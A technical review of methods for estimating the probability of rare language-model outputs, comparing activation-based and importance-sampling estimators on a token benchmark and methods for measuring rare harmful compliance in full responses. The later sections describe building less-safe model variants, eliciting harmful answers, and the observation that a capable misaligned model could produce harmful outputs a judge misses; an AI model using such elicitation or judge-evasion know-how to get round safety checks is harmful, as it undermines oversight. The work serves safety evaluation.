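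The calculation also suggests that heavy tails may not account for all of the improvement. The pseudocode gives each coordinate a scale of 1, so a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a variance of 5/3, while the whitened activations have a variance of 1. A Gaussian with variance 5/3 would give the event in the table a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly the same as the independent Student-t in the spread-out direction. If the hex tests kept the scale at 1 throughout, the variance was 3 at 3 degrees of freedom and 1.25 at 10, so the results combine the effects of heavier tails and larger variance. Comparing the default prior with a wider Gaussian would separate these effects.

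The hex test also counted only severe underestimates, so a prior that made every estimate far too high would have scored perfectly. The test therefore cannot show that 3 degrees of freedom or a shared scale is more accurate overall. Parulekar and Liu describe 5 degrees of freedom as a tuned compromise.

### Activations that no input produces

Only finitely many inputs of a given length exist, so almost no point in the 512-dimensional space is an activation that an input produces. This is harmless if real activations are distributed through the region the sampler explores roughly as the prior predicts. But the sampler may reach the target token through combinations of coordinates that the network's earlier layers never produce. The estimate would then be positive even if the true probability were zero.

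Every target token in the benchmark appeared at least five times in the reference runs, so the benchmark cannot show the most extreme case of this error, a positive estimate for a token that the model never predicts. GA-AMLS would probably give such an estimate, and a user could not tell from the output whether the risk was real.

When the splitting method of Webb and colleagues finds a violation, it also produces an input that anyone can run through the network. GA-AMLS produces only activations, and finding a text that leads to one of them would require the search that GA-AMLS was designed to avoid. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining GA-AMLS estimates with checks on real inputs.

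### Cost

GA-AMLS does not run the full model again once it has the recorded activations, but each step still computes the logits of all 48,262 tokens. One level takes 1.8 million steps of about 50 million arithmetic operations each. The median total is around 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per target token.

On the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured a median of 408 seconds per token for multilevel splitting, compared with 1.3 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. Running all 5,926 benchmark cases one after another would take about four weeks. Most of that time does not depend on the size of the model's earlier layers, so the gap with the two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, should narrow on larger models, where their forward and backward passes take longer.

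## How the methods compare and what decides it

The accuracy ranking of the methods depends on whether the evaluator corrects the estimates before scoring them. Wu and Hilton corrected them and found importance sampling the most accurate. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same test cases and found the two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, the least accurate by a wide margin.

### Scores after the fitted correction

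The table gives the mean Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton report over the eight input distributions, after the correction they fitted on tokens of known probability. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

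Even the best score in the table, 1.37, is equivalent to every estimate being 3.7 times too low or about ten times too high. GLD's loss is only 4% to 5% lower than the constant's, so the ratio of a margin's mean to its standard deviation predicts very little about how rare a token is. QLD's loss is 32% lower on the 1-layer model and 18% lower on the 4-layer model. Wu and Hilton ran QLD with the sign error that Parulekar and Liu later fixed, so the corrected method would probably do somewhat better.

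Unlike MHIS, ITGIS gets steadily worse with depth. ARC believes this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and their outputs are more likely to depend on interactions between tokens. That would hurt ITGIS more than MHIS, because ITGIS scores each token by its average linear effect, while MHIS scores the whole input.

This explanation is a plausible conjecture. One could test it by measuring how well the gradients predict the change in the target logit when a token is replaced, and checking whether ITGIS fails where the predictions are poor. There is only one model at each depth, so other differences between the three models could also contribute. The gap at 2 layers (1.70 against 1.65) is too small to mean much.

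### The in-context task

The icl distribution gives the best support for the explanation. Its prompts pair letters with words and end with a letter whose word the model should recall. On the 1-layer model, ITGIS has the lower loss, 0.80 against 1.23 for MHIS. On the 4-layer model, MHIS has a loss of 0.55, equivalent to every estimate being 2.5 times too low, while ITGIS has a loss of 2.30, not far below the average loss of a constant estimate.

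Recalling the right word usually takes two attention heads in successive layers. The first marks each word with the token before it, and the second attends to a word marked with the current letter. A 1-layer model has no later layer for the second head, so its output presumably depends more on which words appear than on which letters precede them. ITGIS can handle that by making the helpful words more likely. In a model that does match letters to words, the target word helps only if the letter before it is also the last letter of the prompt, and no product proposal does well when two tokens must match.

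Parulekar and Liu reran both methods, scored them without the correction, and found the same reversal. On their near-symmetric loss, ITGIS scores 38, 26 and 940 on icl for models with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and MHIS scores 219, 97 and 39. The 2-layer scores don't fit the simple explanation well, because two layers are enough for the matching mechanism, yet ITGIS still does better than MHIS. Perhaps the 2-layer model barely uses the mechanism on these prompts. Changing only the final letter and measuring how far the target logit falls would help to settle this.

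### Spanish tokens and other differences between inputs

Importance sampling beats QLD on the benchmark as a whole, but QLD beats MHIS on the distribution of Spanish tokens at all three model sizes. The raw scores suggest that QLD wins here because MHIS does badly, not because activations on Spanish text suit QLD's independence assumption. Both methods have a worse raw loss on Spanish than their own average at every model size, and MHIS reaches 744 on the 4-layer model against an average of 380. ITGIS also has a better raw loss than MHIS on Spanish at every size. The random walk may be the problem, for example if it gets stuck or if the temperature suits other inputs better, but there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

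The raw scores also suggest that depth is only part of the explanation. ITGIS has a lower loss than MHIS on six of the eight distributions with 1 layer and with 2 layers, but on only two with 4 layers, which fits an explanation by depth. However, ITGIS has the lower loss on camel and spanish at every depth, and MHIS has the lower loss on hex and colon at every depth, so for those four distributions the kind of input matters more than the number of layers.

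An audience member asked Hilton why the spread between distributions was so large. It was especially wide for QLD. Hilton answered that some distributions might just be much easier than others. The spread is well documented but still mostly unexplained.

### Scores of the raw estimates

On the raw estimates, Parulekar and Liu's loss is nearly symmetric at α = 1.5 and penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates at α = 2.

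| Loss and model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| α = 2, 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2, 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, QLD beats MHIS in all 24 combinations of model and distribution, and ITGIS beats QLD in only two, both on icl. This reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking, mainly because ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest tokens. The fitted correction had made those zeros nearly harmless.

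For example, suppose a method gives the exact answer down to 10⁻⁸ and zero for anything rarer. Its zeros still identify the tokens between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The correction can replace each zero with about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which gives an Itakura–Saito loss of only 0.2 per token. Without a correction, the loss for each zero averages about 60 at α = 1.5. Sorting tokens by rarity therefore improves a method's corrected score, and ITGIS and MHIS sort them well.

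QLD almost never returns zero, but its raw estimates are far too high. Its average of 67 on the 1-layer model is equivalent to overestimating every token's probability by a factor of about 1,300. The average weights the worst tokens heavily, so the typical error is smaller. GA-AMLS's average of 17 is equivalent to an error of a factor of about 110 in either direction. In the scatterplots, GA-AMLS's estimates are closest to the true values overall, but they are more scattered than QLD's.

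Every target token has a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so always guessing 10⁻⁷, without running any model, is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, that guess has a loss of at most 16.2 on any token, and about 4.6 on average if the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. No method in the table has an average loss below 16.2. At α = 2, always guessing 10⁻⁶ has a loss of at most 6.7, and no method averages below that either.

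The guess has an unfair advantage because it uses the range from which the test cases came, which nobody would know for a real rare output. Occasional very large errors also weigh heavily in the averages, even for methods whose estimates are usually reasonable. Still, the errors in the raw estimates are large enough to make them worse, on average, than a sensible constant. Wu and Hilton's table shows that the methods carry information about individual tokens, but turning that information into a reliable estimate is a separate and still largely unsolved problem.

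### Why the loss reverses the ranking

GA-AMLS beats QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations at α = 1.5, but QLD beats GA-AMLS in all 24 at α = 2. The ranking also reverses between two older losses, with GA-AMLS ahead on squared error in log space and QLD ahead on Itakura–Saito loss, so the reversal isn't specific to the new loss.

Two hypothetical methods show the same pattern. Method A overestimates every token's probability by a factor of 400. Method B is off by a factor of 10 on 99 tokens out of 100, half of them too high and half too low, and underestimates the remaining token's probability by a factor of 10,000.

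| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: always 400 times too high | 36 | 5.0 |
| B: usually within ten times, once far too low | 4.9 | 104 |

At α = 2, nearly all of B's loss comes from one token. This happens in the real scores too. A single estimate of zero for a token with probability 7 × 10⁻⁸ gives a loss of about 210,000, which adds about 800 to the average over 256 tokens. QLD's loss is below 10 in 16 of the 24 combinations but 799 on icl with 2 layers, so one such estimate could account for the difference.

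Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the use. Auditors looking for catastrophic risks might prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS might suit applications where false alarms are a greater concern. The advice for auditors seems too generous to QLD. Its estimates are not upper bounds, and on hex with 2 layers its loss at α = 2 is 14,600, which can only come from severe underestimates. Someone who wants a cautious estimate could also multiply every GA-AMLS estimate by a safety factor. Multiplying method B's estimates by 100 cuts its loss at α = 2 from 104 to 4.6, slightly better than A. Some of QLD's lead at α = 2 therefore reflects a bias that could be added to any method, and a fairer comparison would use a separately chosen safety factor for each one.

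GA-AMLS's weakness at α = 1.5 is also concentrated in one distribution. Its near-tie with QLD on the 2-layer model comes entirely from hex, where it scores 273. Over the other seven distributions, it averages 19 and QLD averages 52. This is one of the few failures whose explanation has been tested, in the small experiment that varied the prior's tails.

### Rarer tokens and noisy references

QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens, whose reference values are also the least certain. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the tokens by the number of hits in the reference runs. Each cell gives the loss at α = 1.5, first for QLD and then for GA-AMLS.

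| Reference hits | Probability from | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 / 18 | 108 / 18 | 95 / 19 |
| 20–49 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 96 / 19 | 76 / 17 | 72 / 16 |
| 50–199 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 / 16 | 51 / 21 | 45 / 12 |
| 200–1,999 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 34 / 21 | 36 / 28 | 33 / 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 14 / 13 | 15 / 89 | 10 / 31 |

If we drop the tokens with fewer than 20 hits, QLD overtakes GA-AMLS on the 2-layer model, with a pooled loss of about 38 compared with 45 for GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS still does better on the other two models. Parulekar and Liu therefore don't claim that GA-AMLS is always better, even on the near-symmetric loss.

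However, noise in the references probably does not explain why GA-AMLS looked good. References with 50 to 199 hits have a relative error of at most about 14%, and GA-AMLS still leads on them by a wide margin at every depth. Dropping the rarest tokens changes the result mainly because it removes the cases where QLD is worst. When Parulekar and Liu gave rarer tokens extra weight at α = 1.5, GA-AMLS also stayed ahead after they removed the noisiest references. At α = 2, the extra weight narrowed QLD's lead but did not reverse it.

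The constant ε complicates the comparison more, because it caps the penalty for an underestimate at a much lower level for rare tokens. Suppose one estimate in twenty is practically zero. These failures would add about 86 to the average loss in the table's bottom row but only about 2 in the top row. So GA-AMLS's poor result on the more common tokens with 2 layers doesn't have to mean that it fails more often there. It could fail just as often on the rarest tokens with little effect on its score. The penalty for overestimates has no such cap in this range, so QLD's errors count in full.

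This probably doesn't explain all of GA-AMLS's lead, because GA-AMLS also does better at all three sizes on squared error in log space, which has no cap. But the individual rows of the table are weaker evidence than they appear.

The table also shows why calibrating QLD on common tokens would not work well. If QLD overestimated every probability in a row by the same factor, its losses on the 1-layer model would correspond to a factor of about 80 for the more common tokens in the bottom row and about 5,000 for the rarest tokens in the top row. An auditor who measured the factor of 80 by naive sampling and divided all the estimates by it would still be about 60 times too high on the rarest tokens.

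### Cost with many targets

QLD and GA-AMLS reuse one set of recorded activations for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need a new set of model runs for each.

At the speeds Parulekar and Liu measured on the 2-layer model, QLD takes under 6 minutes for 256 targets, not counting the shared model runs. ITGIS takes about 5 hours, MHIS over 9 hours and GA-AMLS about 29 hours.

Naive sampling also compares better as the number of targets grows, because the same runs can be used for every target. With one target, ITGIS uses 65,536 runs, and naive sampling with that many would almost never see a token of probability 10⁻⁷. With 256 targets, ITGIS uses about 17 million runs. The same number of naive samples would give about 17 hits for a token of probability 10⁻⁶, or a relative error of 24%, with no assumption about the model. For the whole vocabulary, ITGIS would need 3.2 billion runs, three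 quarters of the number that produced the reference values. Importance sampling is therefore most useful when only a few particular outputs matter.

The same contrast appears when the definition of the event changes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample responses only from the original model and can reuse them for a new definition. But an importance sampling proposal built for the old definition may miss responses that fit the new one.

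### How each method fails

Importance sampling has the most predictable direction of error, because when it fails, it has usually missed triggers and underestimated the probability. It also tends to underestimate a language model's total probability for a text, summed over all the ways of splitting the text into tokens. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) compares importance sampling on this task with a method that gives a guaranteed lower bound. The importance sampling estimate fell below that bound in more than half of the cases for every pairing of model and dataset, and in 82% of cases for the worst pairing.

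The methods that model activations have no built-in tendency to overestimate or underestimate. On this benchmark, QLD mostly overestimates and GA-AMLS errs in both directions, but these patterns may not hold for other models or inputs.

An estimate of zero is the clearest warning sign any of these methods gives, because it shows the user that the search found nothing. This makes ITGIS and MHIS easier to use safely than their raw scores suggest. A positive estimate of 10⁻⁸ from QLD or GA-AMLS looks the same whether it is accurate or wrong by a factor of a thousand, and repeating the run rarely reveals the difference. The signs in the last column of the table below are worth checking, but most of them can be absent when the estimate is badly wrong.

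| Method | What it assumes | Structure that satisfies it | Error when it fails | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Each token raises the target logit by itself | A nearly linear model with one kind of trigger | Usually too low, often zero | No hits, or a few hits with most of the weight |
| MHIS | The target logit rises step by step towards every kind of trigger | Partial triggers that already raise the logit | Usually too low, often zero | No hits, or walks from different starting points that disagree |
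| GLD | The margin is normally distributed | Many small, independent contributions and no clusters | Either direction | A skewed or clumped histogram of margins |
| QLD | The two parts of the activation are independent and both make the event rare | Jointly normal activations, with several rival tokens close to the target | Mostly too high on the benchmark, but can be far too low | The sizes of the two parts rise and fall together across samples |
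| Splitting on inputs | The score rises gradually and the walk can reach every region | Continuous inputs and a smooth score | Usually too low | Many tied scores, or runs that disagree |
| GA-AMLS | The prior matches real activations far from their mean | Independent, heavy-tailed coordinates | Either direction, with some severe underestimates | The estimate changes a lot with a different prior |
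| Cumulant propagation | Low-order cumulants capture the dependence that matters | Wide, shallow networks with random weights | Either direction | A negative probability, or a large change at the next order |

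## Whole responses from large language models

The benchmark tests one predicted token, and only the input is random. A chatbot samples hundreds of tokens for each answer, and a behaviour such as giving harmful instructions can be worded in a huge number of ways. Most work on this harder problem dates from 2025 and 2026. It usually keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's response has some property. Some methods reweight samples, and their estimates approach the true probability as the number of samples grows. Others measure a trend where the behaviour is common and extend it to where the behaviour is rare. More samples make the measured trend more precise, but they cannot show whether it continues where the behaviour is rare.

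### Weights multiply over tokens

If the responses come from an altered model q instead of the target model p, the importance weight of a whole response is a product with one factor for each token:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

where r_t is the probability of token t under p divided by its probability under q, both given the earlier tokens. The logarithm of w is a sum of T terms, so its variance tends to grow with length.

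Suppose each token independently adds 0.05 to the variance of ln w. This is a small difference between the models, since the ratio for one token is typically within about 25% of its usual value. Over 100 tokens, the variance of ln w is 5. If ln w is normal with variance s², the variance of w divided by its squared mean is e^(s²) − 1, which is 147 here. The table assumes that every response shows the behaviour, so unequal weights are the only source of error.

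| Tokens | Variance of ln w | Relative variance of one draw | Draws for 10% error | Share of draws with half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 65 | 24% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 11 | 1,100 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 147 | 15,000 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 0.08% |
| 500 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹² | 1 in 3.5 million |

When responses are 500 tokens long, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of the draws that make up half the total, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

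Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate this problem from the scarcity of hits. If a share r of the draws show the behaviour, the relative variance of one draw is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r,

where χ² is the relative variance of the weights among the hits. For naive sampling of an event with probability 10⁻⁶, the first term is about a million and the second is zero. An altered model that shows the behaviour half the time reduces the first term to 1. But if χ² is 147, the second term is 294, and most of the remaining error comes from unequal weights.

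The χ² estimated from a batch of responses can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces one kind of misbehavior. The same problem arises with the proposal N(5, 1) and the event |Z| > 5, because the proposal almost never produces samples below −5.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues create versions of the target model that answer harmful requests more often, sample responses from one version, and reweight the harmful responses. They also limit the spread of the weights.

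One way to limit the variance of the weights is to let the altered model write only the first part of the response and the target model write the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so the weight stops changing. In the example with 0.05 per token, switching after 20 of the 100 tokens would reduce the relative variance from 147 to 1.7. This suits behaviours that depend mostly on how the response begins, which may include compliance with a harmful request.

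They also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. With equal shares, the ratio at each token can't exceed 2, but the product over 100 tokens can reach 2¹⁰⁰. The weight for a whole response would be at most 2 if they instead chose one of the models at random for each response and used the mixture's probability in the weight.

The cross-entropy method, run on a tenth of the requests, sets the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point. The same altered model is then used for every request.

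The main test gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (text meant to get past safety training). A separate judge model classified which responses were harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the top-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

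Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling, using 1,000 reweighted responses per request, with direct sampling, using 10,000. They report that importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. On small sets of leading but harmless questions, it also did at least as well as direct sampling for flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

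The check against direct sampling provides little evidence about accuracy for probabilities below 10⁻⁴, because it leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a sample of 10,000 responses includes a harmful one about 10% of the time. The request enters the comparison only in those cases, and the direct estimate is then at least ten times too high. A correct importance sampling estimate would therefore look at least ten times too low.

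The judge's errors also limit how small a probability can be measured. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the estimated probability will settle near 10⁻⁴ even if the model never produces a harmful response. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge misses.

### Checking estimates down to 10⁻⁹

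Yang and colleagues chose simpler events so that they could measure much smaller probabilities. In their main test, the event is that a given token appears in a sampled response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To get a reference value, they generate ordinary responses and, for each one, add up the probabilities the model gives the target token at each position, up to its first appearance. The expected value of this sum equals the probability that the token appears.

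For example, if a token has probability 10⁻⁹ at each of 50 positions, every response contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, even though the token almost never appears. The same responses provide reference values for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest 50-token events on GPT-2 Small, the reference had a relative error of 0.74%. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the response is harmful", which depends on the whole text.

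For each event, Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce that event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. The penalty's strength changes during training depending on how unequal the importance weights are. They then draw new responses from the trained copy and reweight them.

They count how many responses a method needs for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. This is a loose standard, which naive sampling meets with about 3/p responses, because a single hit is enough. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the averages were:

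| Length of response | Responses from the trained copy | Gain over naive sampling, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 949 times |

The required number of responses grew much more slowly than it would if every token added the same variance to ln w. This may be because the penalty applies at every token. On the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, 10-token events in the same range needed 1,445 responses.

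Training is worthwhile only for rare events, because each copy takes 38,400 training responses. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed about 60 times as many responses as naive sampling, including those used for training. The method was also less effective for events that can happen in many ways. For the rarest event in which three particular tokens had to appear in a fixed order, naive sampling needed 2,090 times as many responses as the method, not counting training. The ratio was 196 when the same tokens could appear in any order.

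These results depend on a training signal that favours the event. For a single token, the token's own log-probability is a natural choice. For a harmful behaviour, the signal would have to favour every common way of doing it. If the signal neglects one of these ways, the copy may rarely use it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The penalty cannot correct this error. Yang and colleagues say that the signal can also favour harmless responses, since these waste samples but add nothing to the estimate.

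### A random walk over completions

The approach of Dorman and colleagues needs no altered model. Like MHIS, it samples from a tilted distribution,

q(y) = p(y)·exp(θ·s(y))/Z(θ),

but here y is a whole completion, s(y) is a score for it, and θ controls the strength of the tilt. Each step cuts the current completion at a random point and lets the original model write a new ending. Because the new text comes from p itself, the model's probabilities cancel from the acceptance rule. For completions of fixed length, the walk accepts the new version y′ with probability

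min(1, exp(θ·(s(y′) − s(y)))).

With θ = 1, for example, it always accepts a higher score and accepts a drop of 3 points about 5% of the time.

A single strong tilt would produce few ordinary completions, making Z(θ) hard to estimate. Dorman and colleagues therefore use ten tilts in each direction, from weak to strong, and combine the samples with a method from chemistry called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. The method treats all the samples as draws from one large mixture and solves for the unknown Z values together. It works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores.

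The experiment used TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to generate 100-token completions of a single prompt. The scores included a readability index based on word and sentence length, and the log-probability of the completion. For each score, the walks generated about 8 million completions and direct sampling generated about 4.2 million. Both methods used roughly the same number of tokens, because each step of the walk rewrites only half a completion on average.

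The walks gave estimates even for scores where direct sampling found few or no completions, and some were orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. Dorman and colleagues could use direct sampling to check only the estimates for more common scores. For the rest, they compared separate walks and tested whether longer walks changed the result. Doubling the length changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value. They conclude that the tail values are probably of the right order of magnitude.

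Many of the least readable completions found by the walks repeated a syllable dozens of times, a failure that nobody had specified in advance. The model gave this text a high probability. Such completions can trap the walk because nearly every new ending lowers the score. Capping the readability score at 15 reduced this problem.

Yang and colleagues later tested the method on their token events, whose probabilities were known, using slightly more computing power than their own method used. It was accurate for moderately common events but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The tilt only affects which endings the walk keeps, so the unaltered model must still produce the rare token by chance. The walk therefore needs a score that rises in small steps towards the event.

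### Copying promising beginnings

Multilevel splitting copies samples that come close to the event. For text, a natural version copies unfinished responses that seem likely to lead to the event. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained functions to estimate how unfinished text would score once completed. Yang and colleagues object that, for a yes/no event, this training needs examples of the event, which are hard to get when it is rare.

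Liu and colleagues avoid this training by using weighted ensemble, which generates N responses in parallel, each with a weight of 1/N. Every few tokens, the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups and resamples within each group so that all groups contain about the same number of responses. It divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. The estimate is the total weight of the completed responses that show the behaviour.

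For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished responses look ordinary and 10 look promising. Resampling leaves 500 in each group. Each ordinary response has a weight of 0.00198 and each promising one a weight of 0.00002. If 50 promising responses and no ordinary ones end in the behaviour, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001.

The estimate is right on average however the responses are grouped, but good groups reduce its variance. Scoring unfinished responses with the final judge works poorly near the start, because the first few words may not indicate what the rest will say. The best versions therefore group responses by the model's internal activations early on and by the judge's score later.

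One test estimated how often TinyStories-33M continues a particular story opening in a toxic way. Each method ran 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The row for naive sampling is calculated from the reference probability.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs giving zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
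| Importance sampling from an altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

Judged by variance, the best version only matches naive sampling with 2.2 times as many samples, and the other three methods are worse than naive sampling. But they return zero much less often, so a few very high estimates probably cause most of their variance. The averages also look more accurate than the data can show, because the reference comes from about a million direct samples with only 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of 28%.

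Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and 10,000 direct samples as a reference. Weighted ensemble came closest to the reference in the three categories they report in detail. However, the reference probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which naive sampling can measure fairly well with the same budget. The comparison with Angell and colleagues' method is also doubtful. For requests about disinformation, the altered model gave harmful responses 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the target model. The method unsurprisingly saved no samples, since the altered model did not produce harmful responses more often.

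Weighted ensemble did better than the two methods with a specialised proposal when the definition of the event changed. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often a story scored above 5 for toxicity, then reused the same samples to estimate how often one scored above 3. The two methods with a specialised proposal gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best weighted ensemble versions were within about 2% of the reference.

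Four of the five researchers had released another method in August 2026, in the preprint *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*. They now group it with methods that build a proposal for one particular event. Weighted ensemble was partly an attempt to avoid building such a proposal.

Splitting can also work on prompts and responses together. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, an adaptive version designed for models whose internal workings are not available. Its levels are increasingly severe behaviours. Besides the estimate, it produces example prompts and responses at each level, which developers can read.

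### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Reweighting needs the probability of each response under two models, and the weights may be very unequal. Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, avoids weights altogether. It takes the target model and a less safe variant of it, and mixes their logits at every token:

z = (1 − α)·z_variant + α·z_target.

The mixed model is the variant at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The method measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is fairly common. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the target's compliance rate.

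A simple case shows why a straight line might fit. Suppose the whole answer depends on one token, either "comply" or "refuse". Mixing the logits then makes the log-odds of complying exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, its log-probability almost equals its log-odds, so the log-probability is nearly linear too. This also explains why the method fits only rates below 50%. For longer responses with many possible wordings, the linear fit is an empirical pattern.

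The pattern can break if the two models tend to produce different forms of the behaviour. Suppose there are two forms, A and B. The variant produces A half the time and B once in a billion responses, while the target produces A with probability 10⁻⁶ and B with probability 10⁻⁵. Wherever compliance is common enough to measure, nearly all of it is A, so extrapolating the line gives about 10⁻⁶. The true total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling from the variant would usually miss B too, but would find it with enough samples, whereas taking more samples at the same values of α would not correct the extrapolation.

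Sampling noise matters too, because the line extends well beyond the data. Suppose the rate falls along a perfect line from 50% at α = 0.5 to 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. With 100 responses at each of α = 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, the measured rates would range from 50% to about 2%, and sampling noise alone would typically put the extrapolated estimate off by a factor of about eight.

The published test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 responses. Direct sampling of 100,000 responses per request split these requests into those with at least one compliant response and those with none. The test measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. Extrapolation did as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

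This test measures only whether the estimates rank the requests correctly, so the score would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The saving therefore isn't directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report for estimating the probabilities themselves. The importance sampler in the test also drew whole responses from the less safe variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights more even.

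### Forecasting the worst of many queries

All these estimates are for particular prompts or a specified distribution. A developer may instead have a small sample of queries and want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the queries in the sample that come closest to producing the behaviour.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

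ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, it predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line. The score of the one-in-n query then grows linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger n.

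−ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. For the one-in-10,000 query it falls by a third again, to 6.1, which gives a forecast probability of 0.2%. The forecast for the one-in-100,000 query is 1.7%.

The test used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The test covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

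The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The fit uses only ten queries, so one unusual query can change it a lot.

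In most of these tests, the actual values were probabilities of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. This makes the check precise, but a model can give harmful instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, which is closer to measuring how often a model gives harmful instructions but takes much more computation.

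Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates instead of a fixed text. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

An estimate of F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

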